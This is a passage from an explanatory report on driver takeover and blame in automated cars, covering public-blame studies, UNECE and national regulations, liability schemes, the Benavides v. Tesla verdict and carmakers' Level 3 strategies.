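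In the fifth study, participants rated the machine's blame at about 66 out of 100 and the human's at about 69. A jury that felt this way would not absolve the carmaker. But participants rated each party separately, so they could blame both the driver and the company heavily, unlike jurors who have to divide fault into percentages.

The researchers also point to press coverage of real crashes. After the fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, rumours spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but nobody found evidence that he had. The coverage fits their results, but two or three famous crashes cannot show how people usually react.

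The conclusion about juries is therefore plausible but weakly supported. The case for safety rules does not depend on it. For example, the NTSB's findings about Ford's monitoring system are a reason to regulate such systems, whatever jurors think of drivers.

Awad and colleagues also expect the opposite problem with backup systems like Guardian. If one overrides a careful driver and kills someone, people will blame the machine far more than the driver. Carmakers might then hesitate to sell systems that would save lives overall. Drivers might learn not to correct a mistaken override, so that the blame stays with the machine.

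### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can bear the moral and legal responsibility despite having had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation. This may happen by accident or by design. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish, an anthropologist, bases the idea mainly on two disasters.

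In March 1979 a relief valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Workers had been trying to clear a clogged filter when the trouble began, and it later emerged that management had ignored this recurring fault.

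**Air France Flight 447.** In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. One pilot mistakenly pulled the nose up, so far that the computer rejected its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

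Elish acknowledges that the operators made serious mistakes in both cases, but she objects that the explanation stopped with them and left out the people who had designed the controls or neglected the maintenance. Certification can have the same effect. An aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, the fault can only be the pilot's. Similarly, under the J3016 definition, a Level 2 car has not had a system failure if it misses a stopped lorry that its designers never equipped it to recognise.

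Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish argues that the technicians escaped blame because they had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and because investigators had spent months on the case before the public heard of it. A moral crumple zone is more likely to form when a crash becomes news at once and somebody apparently could have prevented it. The Uber crash in Tempe met both conditions. Within days, the press was reporting the local police chief's preliminary view that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges. The operator was eventually charged.

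Elish's evidence is a few famous accidents and the headlines about them. It shows how an operator can end up with too much of the blame, but not how often this happens. She also covers only public perceptions, not legal liability.

### Being blamed and having control

A driver can be the obvious person to blame without having had much control. A driver has control only if they can see the danger, know that the car will not deal with it, and act in the time left. The Xiaomi driver in Anhui took over within about a second of the warning and still hit the barrier. If he was watching the road beforehand and could not have seen the barrier any sooner, blaming him would make him a moral crumple zone.

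Some designs deliberately put the driver in this position. In 2015 Tesla proposed that its cars should change lanes by themselves only after the driver approved the move with the turn signal. Elish notes that the company was also saying drivers could not yet give up responsibility. Having to signal prompts a careful driver to check the mirrors. It also produces a record that a human approved the lane change, whether or not they checked anything.

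One reply is that many drivers lose control by choice. Someone who starts reading messages at 120 km/h cannot brake in time for a stopped car, but they could have left the phone alone. People don't excuse drunk drivers for reacting slowly. The reply is a good one when the driver knew the car needed watching and chose not to watch it. It also applies to the Uber operator, whose job was to watch the road.

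The reply is weaker when a driver's mind wanders, since people do not choose this and monotonous supervision encourages it. It is also weaker when the driver has misunderstood the car. The Ford driver in San Antonio was wrong to keep looking at the navigation screen, but he had little chance to learn that his car did not respond to stopped vehicles at that speed. Even when a driver is at fault, the carmaker can be at fault for the same crash if it expects some drivers to stop watching and sells a system that is dangerous when they do.

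### Blame for drivers who could hardly have helped

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether the public makes these distinctions. They recruited 250 licensed drivers, of whom 238 passed the attention checks. Each read one story about Robyn, who is supervising a partially automated car. After a long uneventful stretch, the car meets a situation it cannot handle and asks Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes.

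In one version Robyn was paying full attention. In the other four, Robyn was distracted for a short or a long time, either by choice (looking for a podcast or reading the news on the car's screen) or because of a wandering mind (thinking about dinner or a holiday). Participants rated Robyn's awareness and ability to take control, then the responsibility of Robyn, the car and the manufacturer. The fitted equations give these averages out of 100:

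| Robyn's state | Awareness | Ability to take control |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 81 | 75 |
| Briefly distracted | 38 | 45 |
| Distracted for longer | 31 | 37 |

Participants therefore understood that a distracted driver is less able to intervene, but this did not lead them to blame Robyn less or the manufacturer more. They held Robyn mainly responsible, rating the manufacturer roughly 56 points lower and the car 65 points lower. They blamed a distracted Robyn somewhat more than an attentive one, but did not clearly distinguish between reading the news and daydreaming.

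Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable because they think responsibility should not exceed a person's ability to control the outcome. Many participants argued, much like the reply to Elish, that Robyn chose to use the automation, knew the rules and did not follow them. That is a fair criticism of a driver who reads the news. It is harder to apply to one whose mind wanders, and it does not apply to an attentive Robyn who gets no usable warning.

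The study is too small to show that intention makes no difference. Each story had only about 50 participants, and the 99% confidence interval allows a difference of up to ten points between deliberate and accidental distraction. In the published wording, the longer daydream lasts "a few seconds", while the deliberate distraction it was paired with lasts minutes. Participants had a median age of 25, and most had never or rarely driven a car with partial automation. Nobody told them how badly people supervise machines, though an expert witness might explain this to a jury.

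How much people blame a car's occupant seems to depend partly on whether the occupant has controls. Beckers and colleagues cite several studies in which people blamed the car or its maker when the occupant had no wheel, pedals or switch to override it. In one of those studies, people blamed an occupant who could override the car about as much as they blamed an ordinary driver. A steering wheel that nobody could have reached in time may therefore make the occupant look responsible while doing little for safety.

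People may still assign some blame to the user of a car that has no controls. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) ran seven experiments with 2,668 people, comparing the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger in a robotaxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. The vehicle injured a pedestrian in the same way in each case, and none of the three was driving. Participants in both China and South Korea held the owner and the robotaxi passenger more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger, even when the person being judged was not in the car. Participants thought that anyone who uses a driverless car should foresee that it might cause harm, but they did not think that the owner or the robotaxi passenger had more control.

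It is reasonable to blame an owner who ignores a safety recall, because the owner could foresee the danger. That reasoning applies poorly to a robotaxi passenger, who is no better able to check whether the car drives safely than an ordinary taxi passenger is to check the driver.

### When the machine drives alone

The leniency people showed machines in the shared-control studies does not extend to machines that drive alone. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, in which people blamed an automated car more than a human driver who made the same mistake.

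People blamed a machine more than a human driver both for failing at split-second reactions, such as braking for a drunk person who jumps into the road, and for failing at unfamiliar problems, such as crossing the centre line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle. The researchers had thought people might blame the machine more for the first kind of failure but less for the second, because machines should be better at fast reactions than at unfamiliar problems. The difficulty of the situation mattered much more than who was driving. In the second study, the average score per story for human and machine drivers together was 73 for a simple situation, 61 for an unfamiliar one and 47 for a complex one.

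Participants were more likely to expect a mistake from the machine than from the human, so the extra blame did not come from thinking machines were better drivers. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard regardless of how competent they think the machines are, but their data cannot confirm this.

Other experiments disagree about whether people judge automation more or less harshly than human drivers. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes one in which people held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident. In another, people judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it and thought that its victims deserved more compensation. The results may depend on whether a human was also in the car, what went wrong and who took part.

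### Aversion to machines making moral decisions

Bigman and Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018) investigated whether people want machines to make such decisions in the first place, regardless of what the machines can do. The first of its nine studies was about driving.

In one study, researchers told 242 Americans and Canadians that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half then read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and half that an autonomous computer program would. All rated how acceptable this was on a scale from 1 to 5. The human driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80. The difference is very large, at 1.6 standard deviations, but 2.80 is close to the middle of the scale, so participants did not reject the program outright. A computer that decided on parole for prisoners averaged 1.80 in another study,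 and one that ordered a failed missile strike averaged 1.69.

The driving study did not describe a specific decision or say which driver was safer. Participants may have pictured a trolley problem, or they may have doubted that the program would drive well. Bigman and Gray addressed the second possibility in other fields by telling participants the outcome. In one medical story, the decision is whether to give a child an operation that could prevent paralysis but has a 5% chance of killing him. Even when the operation succeeded, people found it less acceptable for a computer to have made the decision (2.71) than for a doctor (3.43).

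Participants also rated how far each decision-maker could think and feel. They rated computers as somewhat able to think but almost unable to feel, and these ratings statistically explained much of the aversion. This is consistent with people wanting a moral decision-maker to have a mind. However, when the researchers tried making a machine seem more human, it did not reduce the aversion.

They tested three ways of reducing the aversion, all with the story about the operation:

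| What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|
| The computer only advises | 64 of 100 people wanted a doctor advised by the computer, 32 a doctor alone and 4 the computer alone |
| The computer speaks with feeling and claims to have emotions | No significant change in acceptability (2.43 against 2.29) |
| The computer is more often right, and people compare it directly with the doctor | 72% chose the computer when it had a 95% success rate and the doctor 75%; only 7% chose it when both had 75% |
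| The computer is more often right, but people rate it or the doctor on its own | A higher success rate made no significant difference |

The result for expertise suggests that most people will let a machine decide if it is clearly better and they can see the comparison. Even when participants rated the computer on its own, they had been told that doctors in general succeed 75% of the time, but this did not have the same effect as a direct comparison. A carmaker may therefore persuade more people by placing its safety record beside that of human drivers than by quoting it alone, provided that the comparison is fair.

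The preference for a machine that only advises is harder to apply to cars. A surgeon can consider a recommendation and disagree, but a driver has time for that only in slower decisions, such as whether to go round a fallen branch. Bigman and Gray did not ask whether participants would still want a human to have the final say with only two seconds to decide.

People agree more about what a car should ignore. *Life and death decisions*, a later paper from Gray's laboratory, reports a survey of 843 Americans who could say that a car should ignore personal features when choosing whom to save and whom to kill. Over 92% preferred the car to ignore gender, 89% fitness and 85% social status. This agrees with the German commission's ban on such distinctions. The exception was obeying the law, with 53% wanting the car to spare people who were obeying it over people who were breaking it. The wording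 of such questions matters, because an option to "treat people equally" sounds better than one to "kill people indiscriminately", although a car might do the same thing under either description.

### From questionnaires to juries and buyers

Participants in these studies know that the deaths are hypothetical. Awad and colleagues point out that when other researchers have found differences between hypothetical and real moral choices, these have mostly been in what people do themselves rather than in how they judge others. If so, the blame experiments are a better guide to how jurors will judge a stranger than surveys are to what buyers will choose for themselves.

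Even so, a participant reads a few sentences and answers alone within minutes. Jurors hear from both sides for days and have to reach a verdict together. They may learn what the car's sensors recorded, how long the driver had to react, or how long the company had known about the fault. Discussion could shrink a small initial bias or enlarge it. Franklin and colleagues think media coverage and social influence would enlarge it, because people tend to adopt the majority view, but they did not test this.

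Stated trust is an even less certain guide to what people will buy. Franklin and colleagues cite evidence that people want automated cars to be many times safer than human drivers before they accept them, but also research in which people said they would feel reasonably safe riding in one and would allow them on public roads. The two findings are compatible if people answer the first question with an ideal in mind and the second thinking of a particular trip. In Franklin and colleagues' own data, people who trusted automated cars more also blamed them more, possibly because they had expected better, but trust accounted for less than 3% of the variation in blame.

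Buyers also consider price, convenience and what their friends drive. Their opinions can change once they own the car, just as some volunteers in the Volvo and Tesla trials changed their habits within a month. A person can sincerely tell a researcher that no computer should make life-and-death decisions, then buy a partly automated car and be reading messages while it drives a month later.

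## What laws and carmakers require of the human

Reading messages at the wheel breaks the rules in a car with partial automation but may be allowed in one with conditional automation. In both cases, the rules for how long drivers may look away and how much warning they need are based on assumptions about human ability. The takeover experiments offer a way to check those assumptions.

Many of the numbers come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations apply well beyond Europe. In countries that use them, an authority has to approve a car model before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards.

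### Ten seconds, then the car stops

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers conditional automation on motorways. It applies to cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed only 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 has the higher limit. A European Commission proposal to the Council of the EU listed further amendments for possible adoption in June 2026.

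The regulation lays down what happens when the car needs its driver back:

1. The car issues a takeover request and shuts off any film or email on its built-in screens.
2. It keeps driving. It may slow down, but it may not stop unless something such as an obstacle requires it.
3. Within four seconds it makes the warning more insistent.
4. If the driver has not responded, it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, no earlier than ten seconds after the request. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes, normally at no more than 4 m/s², until it comes to a standstill in the safest place it can reach. That may be its own lane.

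When an event is known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the car has to request a takeover early enough to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, a car that holds its speed while it waits ten seconds for the driver covers 361 metres, then needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s². The request therefore has to come at least about 520 metres before the exit.

Ten seconds looks like a generous time to wait for the driver. The mean takeover time in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues was 2.72 seconds. In the illustrative distribution used earlier, about 0.3% of drivers had not acted after ten seconds, or about 1% if every driver was holding a phone. The formula that Liang and colleagues fitted to their drivers' preferences implies that ten seconds would satisfy anyone who acts within about 4.5 seconds. If the driver misses the deadline, the car stops, which is dangerous on a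 motorway but much better than driving into the obstacle.

The car must wait ten seconds for the driver to take over, but a hazard may arrive sooner. Regulation 157 requires the car to request a takeover as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a lorry. If a load lands 80 metres ahead of a car travelling at 130 km/h, the car reaches it in 2.2 seconds.

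The regulation requires the car to handle that emergency. When braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent a collision, the car must brake as hard as necessary, up to its limit, or swerve if it can do so safely. More generally, it must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation divides the work as J3016 does but goes further, since J3016 does not guarantee that a Level 3 car can bring itself to a stop.

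Severe failures are the main exception. If the brakes fail or a tyre suddenly loses pressure, the car may start its minimal risk manoeuvre at once. If it can no longer meet the regulation's other requirements, it only has to aim at a safe handover. The driver is then the backup and may have very little time to respond. The regulation also requires the car to recognise every situation in which it needs to hand over. If it misses one, it makes no request, the ten seconds never begin, and the driver has to respond without being asked.

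### Checking that someone can take over

A takeover request is of little use if the driver is asleep or in the back seat, so Regulation 157 requires the car to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls. If these signs stop, the car must warn the driver at once, and issue a takeover request if the driver does not respond within 15 seconds.

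If a driver passes out just after giving the last of these signs, and the manufacturer allows the maximum time at each step, the car might take 30 seconds to detect that the driver is unavailable, warn for 15, and wait 10 more before it starts to brake. At 130 km/h it would travel nearly two kilometres in those 55 seconds with nobody able to take over. That would be unsafe in a Level 2 car, but it is tolerable in a Level 3 car provided that the automation can handle whatever happens in the meantime.

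Blinking and shifting in the seat show that a person is conscious, but not how quickly they could make sense of the traffic. The regulation applies a stricter test at the handover. When a driver responds to a request by taking hold of the wheel, the car must also confirm that they are attentive before it gives up control, for instance by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Narayanan's scheme for returning control lacked this check. The check is still a minimum, since a driver can look at an obstacle without reacting to it.

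The rule about screens fits the experimental evidence well. In the meta-analysis, handheld devices delayed takeovers far more than screens that drivers only looked at. The car can switch off its own screen, but it cannot stop the driver from holding a phone. The regulation leaves the rules on what a driver may do while the car drives to national traffic law.

### Five seconds of looking away

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171*, in force since September 2024, applies specifically to partial automation. It makes drivers responsible at all times and requires them to monitor the road constantly. Its introduction warns that the better the system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and to supervise it less over time.

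The same introduction accepts that software may not be able to follow every country's traffic rules, and holds that the driver's continued involvement makes up for this. The regulation thus depends on a supervisor whose attention it predicts will fade. To close the gap, the car has to watch the driver's eyes and hands and respond in stages. Above 10 km/h, these are the latest times it allows for someone who looks away and does not look back:

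| Seconds since the driver looked away | What the car must have done | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Asked the driver to look at the road | 167 m |
| 8 | Asked more insistently, with sound or vibration | 267 m |
| 13 | Told the driver to take control immediately | 433 m |
| 18 | Begun its response to an unavailable driver, which ends in a stop | 600 m |

The car must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds with the hands off, or after ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road.

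The sequence suits a driver who has fallen asleep, since the car will eventually stop, but it suits a distracted driver less well. A car at 120 km/h needs about 60 metres to stop under full braking, and it will have travelled nearly three times that distance before the first alert. Takeover times do not help in judging these alerts, because the alerts respond to the driver's gaze and may come long before a hazard or just after a collision.

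Ford's system also allowed five seconds, but in San Antonio the driver kept glancing up, which reset the timer. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short glances away from the road, but lets them design it. A look back at the road counts only if it lasts at least 0.2 seconds and is long enough for the situation. The San Antonio driver's last two full glances at the road lasted 0.4 seconds each, which exceeds the minimum, but an approval authority could still decide they were too short for the situation. Euro NCAP's voluntary rating scheme has stricter requirements for both the alert and the look back.

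The regulation states that camera monitoring cannot directly detect "cognitive disengagement", so a driver who faces forward while thinking about something else will pass. Manufacturers must provide free, understandable information about the system's capabilities and limits, and must not mislead buyers about its level of automation. The regulation also states that no authority can guarantee that drivers read or understand this information. Even so, a requirement to inform drivers would have given Ford a reason to tell owners that, when the car is travelling above 65 mph, its cruise control does not slow for stopped vehicles, a limit that its American manual left out.

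If a driver ignores the warnings and the car has to start its unavailability response more than once, the manufacturer must block the system until the driver next starts the car. Tesla's lockout worked in much the same way and seemed to deter drivers better than its reminders did.

### More freedom before the evidence is in

Governments have been extending Regulation 171 since they adopted it. In January 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) agreed a second major revision and sent it for a vote in June, according to the records reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. The revision would widen the scope for hands-free driving and for manoeuvres that the car starts by itself.

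Norway's delegate welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but was concerned that the other changes might bring these systems too close to automated driving. China's delegate asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The head of the drafting group replied that each revision adds new uses and is not meant to correct safety problems in the previous version. The working party's chair said safety data from any delegation would be welcome.

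China's question was a good one. By then the regulation had been in force for 16 months, long enough for some cars to be on the road but probably not for reliable crash statistics. The studies of everyday use suggest that the more a car does by itself, the more its driver treats supervision as optional, which is close to Norway's point. They do not show that letting go of the wheel is dangerous in itself. In the Volvo trial, distraction was common but hands-free driving was rare. A further proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would define "highway-like" roads on which a car would not have to ask the driver to hold the wheel. Norway asked what the safety benefit would be.

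### The global rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted its first rules for automated driving in general, including cars with no driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared method for validating vehicles.

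The forum voted for two texts with the same technical content. One is a global technical regulation, which countries write into their own law. The other is UN Regulation 185, under which participating countries recognise each other's approvals. Regulation 185 can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. In a legal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object, and the regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them do.

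Regulation 157 sets many requirements in seconds and metres. A Japanese delegate explained, in records collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, that the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the car is safe, and monitoring after the car is on sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests. That makes sense for systems that may drive anywhere from a motorway to a city centre, since no single waiting time would suit them all. But outsiders will find it harder to see what a manufacturer has assumed about its drivers.

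The rules distinguish automated features that need a fallback user from those that do not. AUTOCRYPT, which sells cybersecurity to carmakers, explains in *The UN GTR for ADS* that with the first kind, the user must resume driving when asked and the car must verify that the user is ready before it hands over. If nobody is available or nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe, controlled state. In April 2026 SAE International proposed wording clarifying that both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

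The fallback user still has a duty to respond, but the car must be able to cope if they do not. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, likewise argues that the law should not shift responsibility to the user while the system is driving. It also warns against underestimating the demands on people who have to supervise.

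### Four national approaches

These UN rules govern the car. National law decides what the person inside has to do.

**Germany** changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow conditional automation. Section 1b lets the driver turn away from the traffic and the controls while the car drives, but requires them to stay alert enough to take over at any time. They must take over without undue delay when the system issues a takeover request, or when they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system are no longer met.

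The experiments support the first duty fairly well, at least for a driver who is awake and has ten seconds to take over. The second duty is harder to reconcile with permission to look away. A driver reading a long email may feel a burst tyre but will not see that snow has covered the lane markings. How much a court should expect such a driver to notice depends on how it interprets the word "obvious". In the same year, the German Ethics Commission put more of the burden on designers, saying they should make abrupt handovers virtually unnecessary.

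Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a new legal role, the "user-in-charge", for the person in the driver's seat of an authorised self-driving car while the car drives itself. They must be fit to drive and remain responsible for matters such as insurance, but they are immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, including if it speeds or runs a red light. A company has to answer to the regulator for the car's driving.

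The immunity lasts through the takeover request and ends when the transition period ends. The Act requires this period to be long enough for the user to get ready and take control, but does not set a number of seconds. The length can therefore vary with the car and the road, although whoever authorises the car will have to choose a figure, and the slowest drivers matter more to that choice than the average. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. Motorway systems approved under Regulation 157 can already be officially listed as self-driving, through a process set out in the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

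**China** published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721-2026, on 4 August 2026, to take effect on 1 July 2027. According to 蔺 (2026), in the newspaper report *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*, the standard covers conditional and high automation but not automated parking. The car must be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive driver. A conditional system must also monitor the driver's ability to take over. Manufacturers must tell users what the system can do, what its limits are and when the user's role changes. Outside testers will check the manufacturer's safety file with track, road and simulation trials.

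A requirement to monitor "ability" sounds more demanding than the European check for signs of life, but its value will depend on what manufacturers have to measure. Cameras can detect whether a driver's eyes are open but are much worse at predicting whether a driver who looks up will understand what is happening. A Chinese delegate told the UN working party in January that China's rule builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

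**The United States** has no federal standard for driver monitoring, so the NTSB has asked NHTSA to write one. Manufacturers can choose how long drivers may look away and what happens if they exceed that limit. The federal government has mostly been removing vehicle rules. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a survey by the law firm Covington, reports that NHTSA published 14 final rules on 3 June to remove obsolete text. Companies and others had also complained about standards that require manual controls, which can obstruct driverless designs.

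American officials helped write the new global regulation and told the working party they intended to publish the draft for comment. Adopting it would do little for the drivers in this gap, because it applies to systems that perform the whole driving task, which BlueCruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving do not.

### Who pays when the handover fails

A conditionally automated car might prompt its driver to take over because the lane ahead is closed. If the driver keeps typing through the warnings, the car may stop in its lane and a motorcyclist may run into it. If the driver looks up after three seconds and swerves without checking the mirrors, the car may hit a motorcyclist in the next lane. In either case, the injured motorcyclist needs compensation and may not know who or what was driving.

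Under German law, the motorcyclist does not have to prove fault. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for harm from its operation, and compulsory insurance pays. The legislature doubled the maximum liability for deaths and injuries caused by the use of automated driving, to €10 million. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. That would be difficult in the first version, because they ignored the car's request. If the request had come too late, the insurer could try to recover its money from the manufacturer under product liability law.

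Britain reaches a similar result through insurance. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then claim from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. If the driver had already taken control, as in the second version, ordinary motor insurance applies. The user-in-charge's immunity does not affect who pays, because it concerns prosecution.

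Such schemes spare the victim a lawsuit about the handover, but the insurer and the manufacturer may still go to court over it. Regulation 157 requires a data recorder, which helps them because investigators can use it to work out how the system and the driver interacted. The waiting time after a takeover request also affects liability. The car must go on driving safely during that time, so an alarm alone does not make the driver responsible for the next two seconds. If responsibility moved to the driver at once, a manufacturer could escape liability by having its car sound an alarm just before every crash.

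The United States has no such nationwide scheme. An injured person generally sues the driver, the manufacturer or both under state law. The outcome is uncertain for conditional automation, and TimesLIVE cites a 2025 law-journal article that calls the question murky. A verdict in a case involving partial automation gives some idea of how jurors think.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

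Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. The plaintiffs answered that the company had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads it was not designed for. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, making Tesla's share roughly $43 million. With another $200 million in punitive damages, Tesla was liable for about $243 million.

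Awad and colleagues predicted that jurors would blame the human more than the machine when both fail. This jury did, but it also assigned Tesla a third of the fault, and the punitive damages give the company more reason to change its design than that share suggests. One verdict cannot show what juries usually do, and it does not bind other courts. Tesla said immediately that it would appeal.

A jury would find it harder to set percentages of fault for a crash in a conditionally automated car. McGee had a duty to watch the road and failed to keep doing so. A Level 3 driver who bends down to pick up a phone may be doing nothing wrong, as long as they respond when the car issues a takeover request. The jury would first have to decide whether the car should have handled the junction itself, then whether it issued a request and how much time it gave the driver to respond. The more of the driving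 the car was supposed to do, the more of the fault is likely to go to its manufacturer. Analysts quoted by TimesLIVE expect eyes-off technology to shift fault in this way.

In a Level 2 car, Regulation 171 lets the driver override the speed control by pressing the accelerator. At Level 3, Regulation 157 requires a press above a set threshold to trigger a takeover request, and the press must not cause the system to stop meeting its safety requirements. A driver who presses the pedal by accident should therefore keep more of the car's protection at Level 3.

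### Why some carmakers are leaving and others arriving

Like Mercedes-Benz, Stellantis, the group behind Jeep and Peugeot, has pulled back from Level 3. Reuters reported in August 2025 that it had shelved its Level 3 development work. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, an article in the German motor-trade publication Autohaus, says that Mercedes and BMW are leaving Level 3 for now, while driver assistance takes on more tasks and robotaxis spread.

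Money explains much of this. According to a McKinsey survey cited by TimesLIVE, developing a Level 3 motorway system costs up to $1.5 billion, about twice as much as a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. At $1.5 billion, the cost per car would be $15,000 if spread over 100,000 cars, or $1,500 over a million. Carmakers therefore need many buyers, but Mercedes found that low speeds, restricted conditions and geographic limits held demand back. John Krafcik, who used to run Waymo, said that carmakers and customers who had tried Level 3 were finding that the benefits weren't worth the effort.

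Some executives and outside experts also consider it unworkable or unsafe to pass control back and forth between car and driver, and they expect disputes over liability. Bryant Walker Smith argues that because a car must keep driving for six seconds or more after it requests a takeover, the manufacturer has to build one that can recognise its own limits, warn the driver, and then continue safely for hundreds of metres with nobody at the controls. He thinks it would make more sense to offer Level 4 in enough conditions for people to find it useful.

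Regulation 157 strengthens his case. Its ten-second wait is longer than his minimum, and the car must then stop by itself, which takes another nine seconds from 130 km/h at 4 m/s². A car that can do all of this reliably already meets most of the requirements for Level 4 within its domain. The human is still useful for handling severe failures and for continuing the journey so that the car does not stop in a live lane. The best engineering argument for keeping conditional automation is that removing the human would mean solving those cases too, and the last few may cost more than all the rest.

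Ford and General Motors have announced eyes-off systems for 2028, and Honda plans one too. Ford wants to put its system in affordable electric cars. Doug Field, a senior Ford executive, told Reuters that it could start saving drivers time immediately. An eyes-off system could let a driver work for half an hour on the motorway, which no supervised system allows, and carmakers hope to charge for this upfront or by subscription. Joel Johnson, a strategist who has worked with GM, thinks carmakers also want to fend off competition from Waymo.

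China is both a larger market and a source of competition for Western carmakers. According to 蔺, two Level 3 models received conditional permits there in 2025, and an academic who studies the industry expects the technology to reach scale between the second half of 2026 and 2027. An economist in the same article says companies will need to be able to take responsibility for accidents that happen while the automation is in use. Chinese brands include advanced Level 2 features in the price of the car, which makes it harder for Western rivals to charge extra for theirs.

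No company is reported to have pulled back from Level 3 because drivers failed to respond to takeover requests. Few Level 3 cars were ever on the road, and they mostly operated at low speeds, so their withdrawal provides little evidence about whether people can take over when asked. Mercedes still plans an improved Level 3 system in a few years. Meanwhile, it is concentrating on features for city streets that the driver must supervise. City streets have more hazards than motorways, and the driver has to notice the car's mistakes without a prompt from the car.
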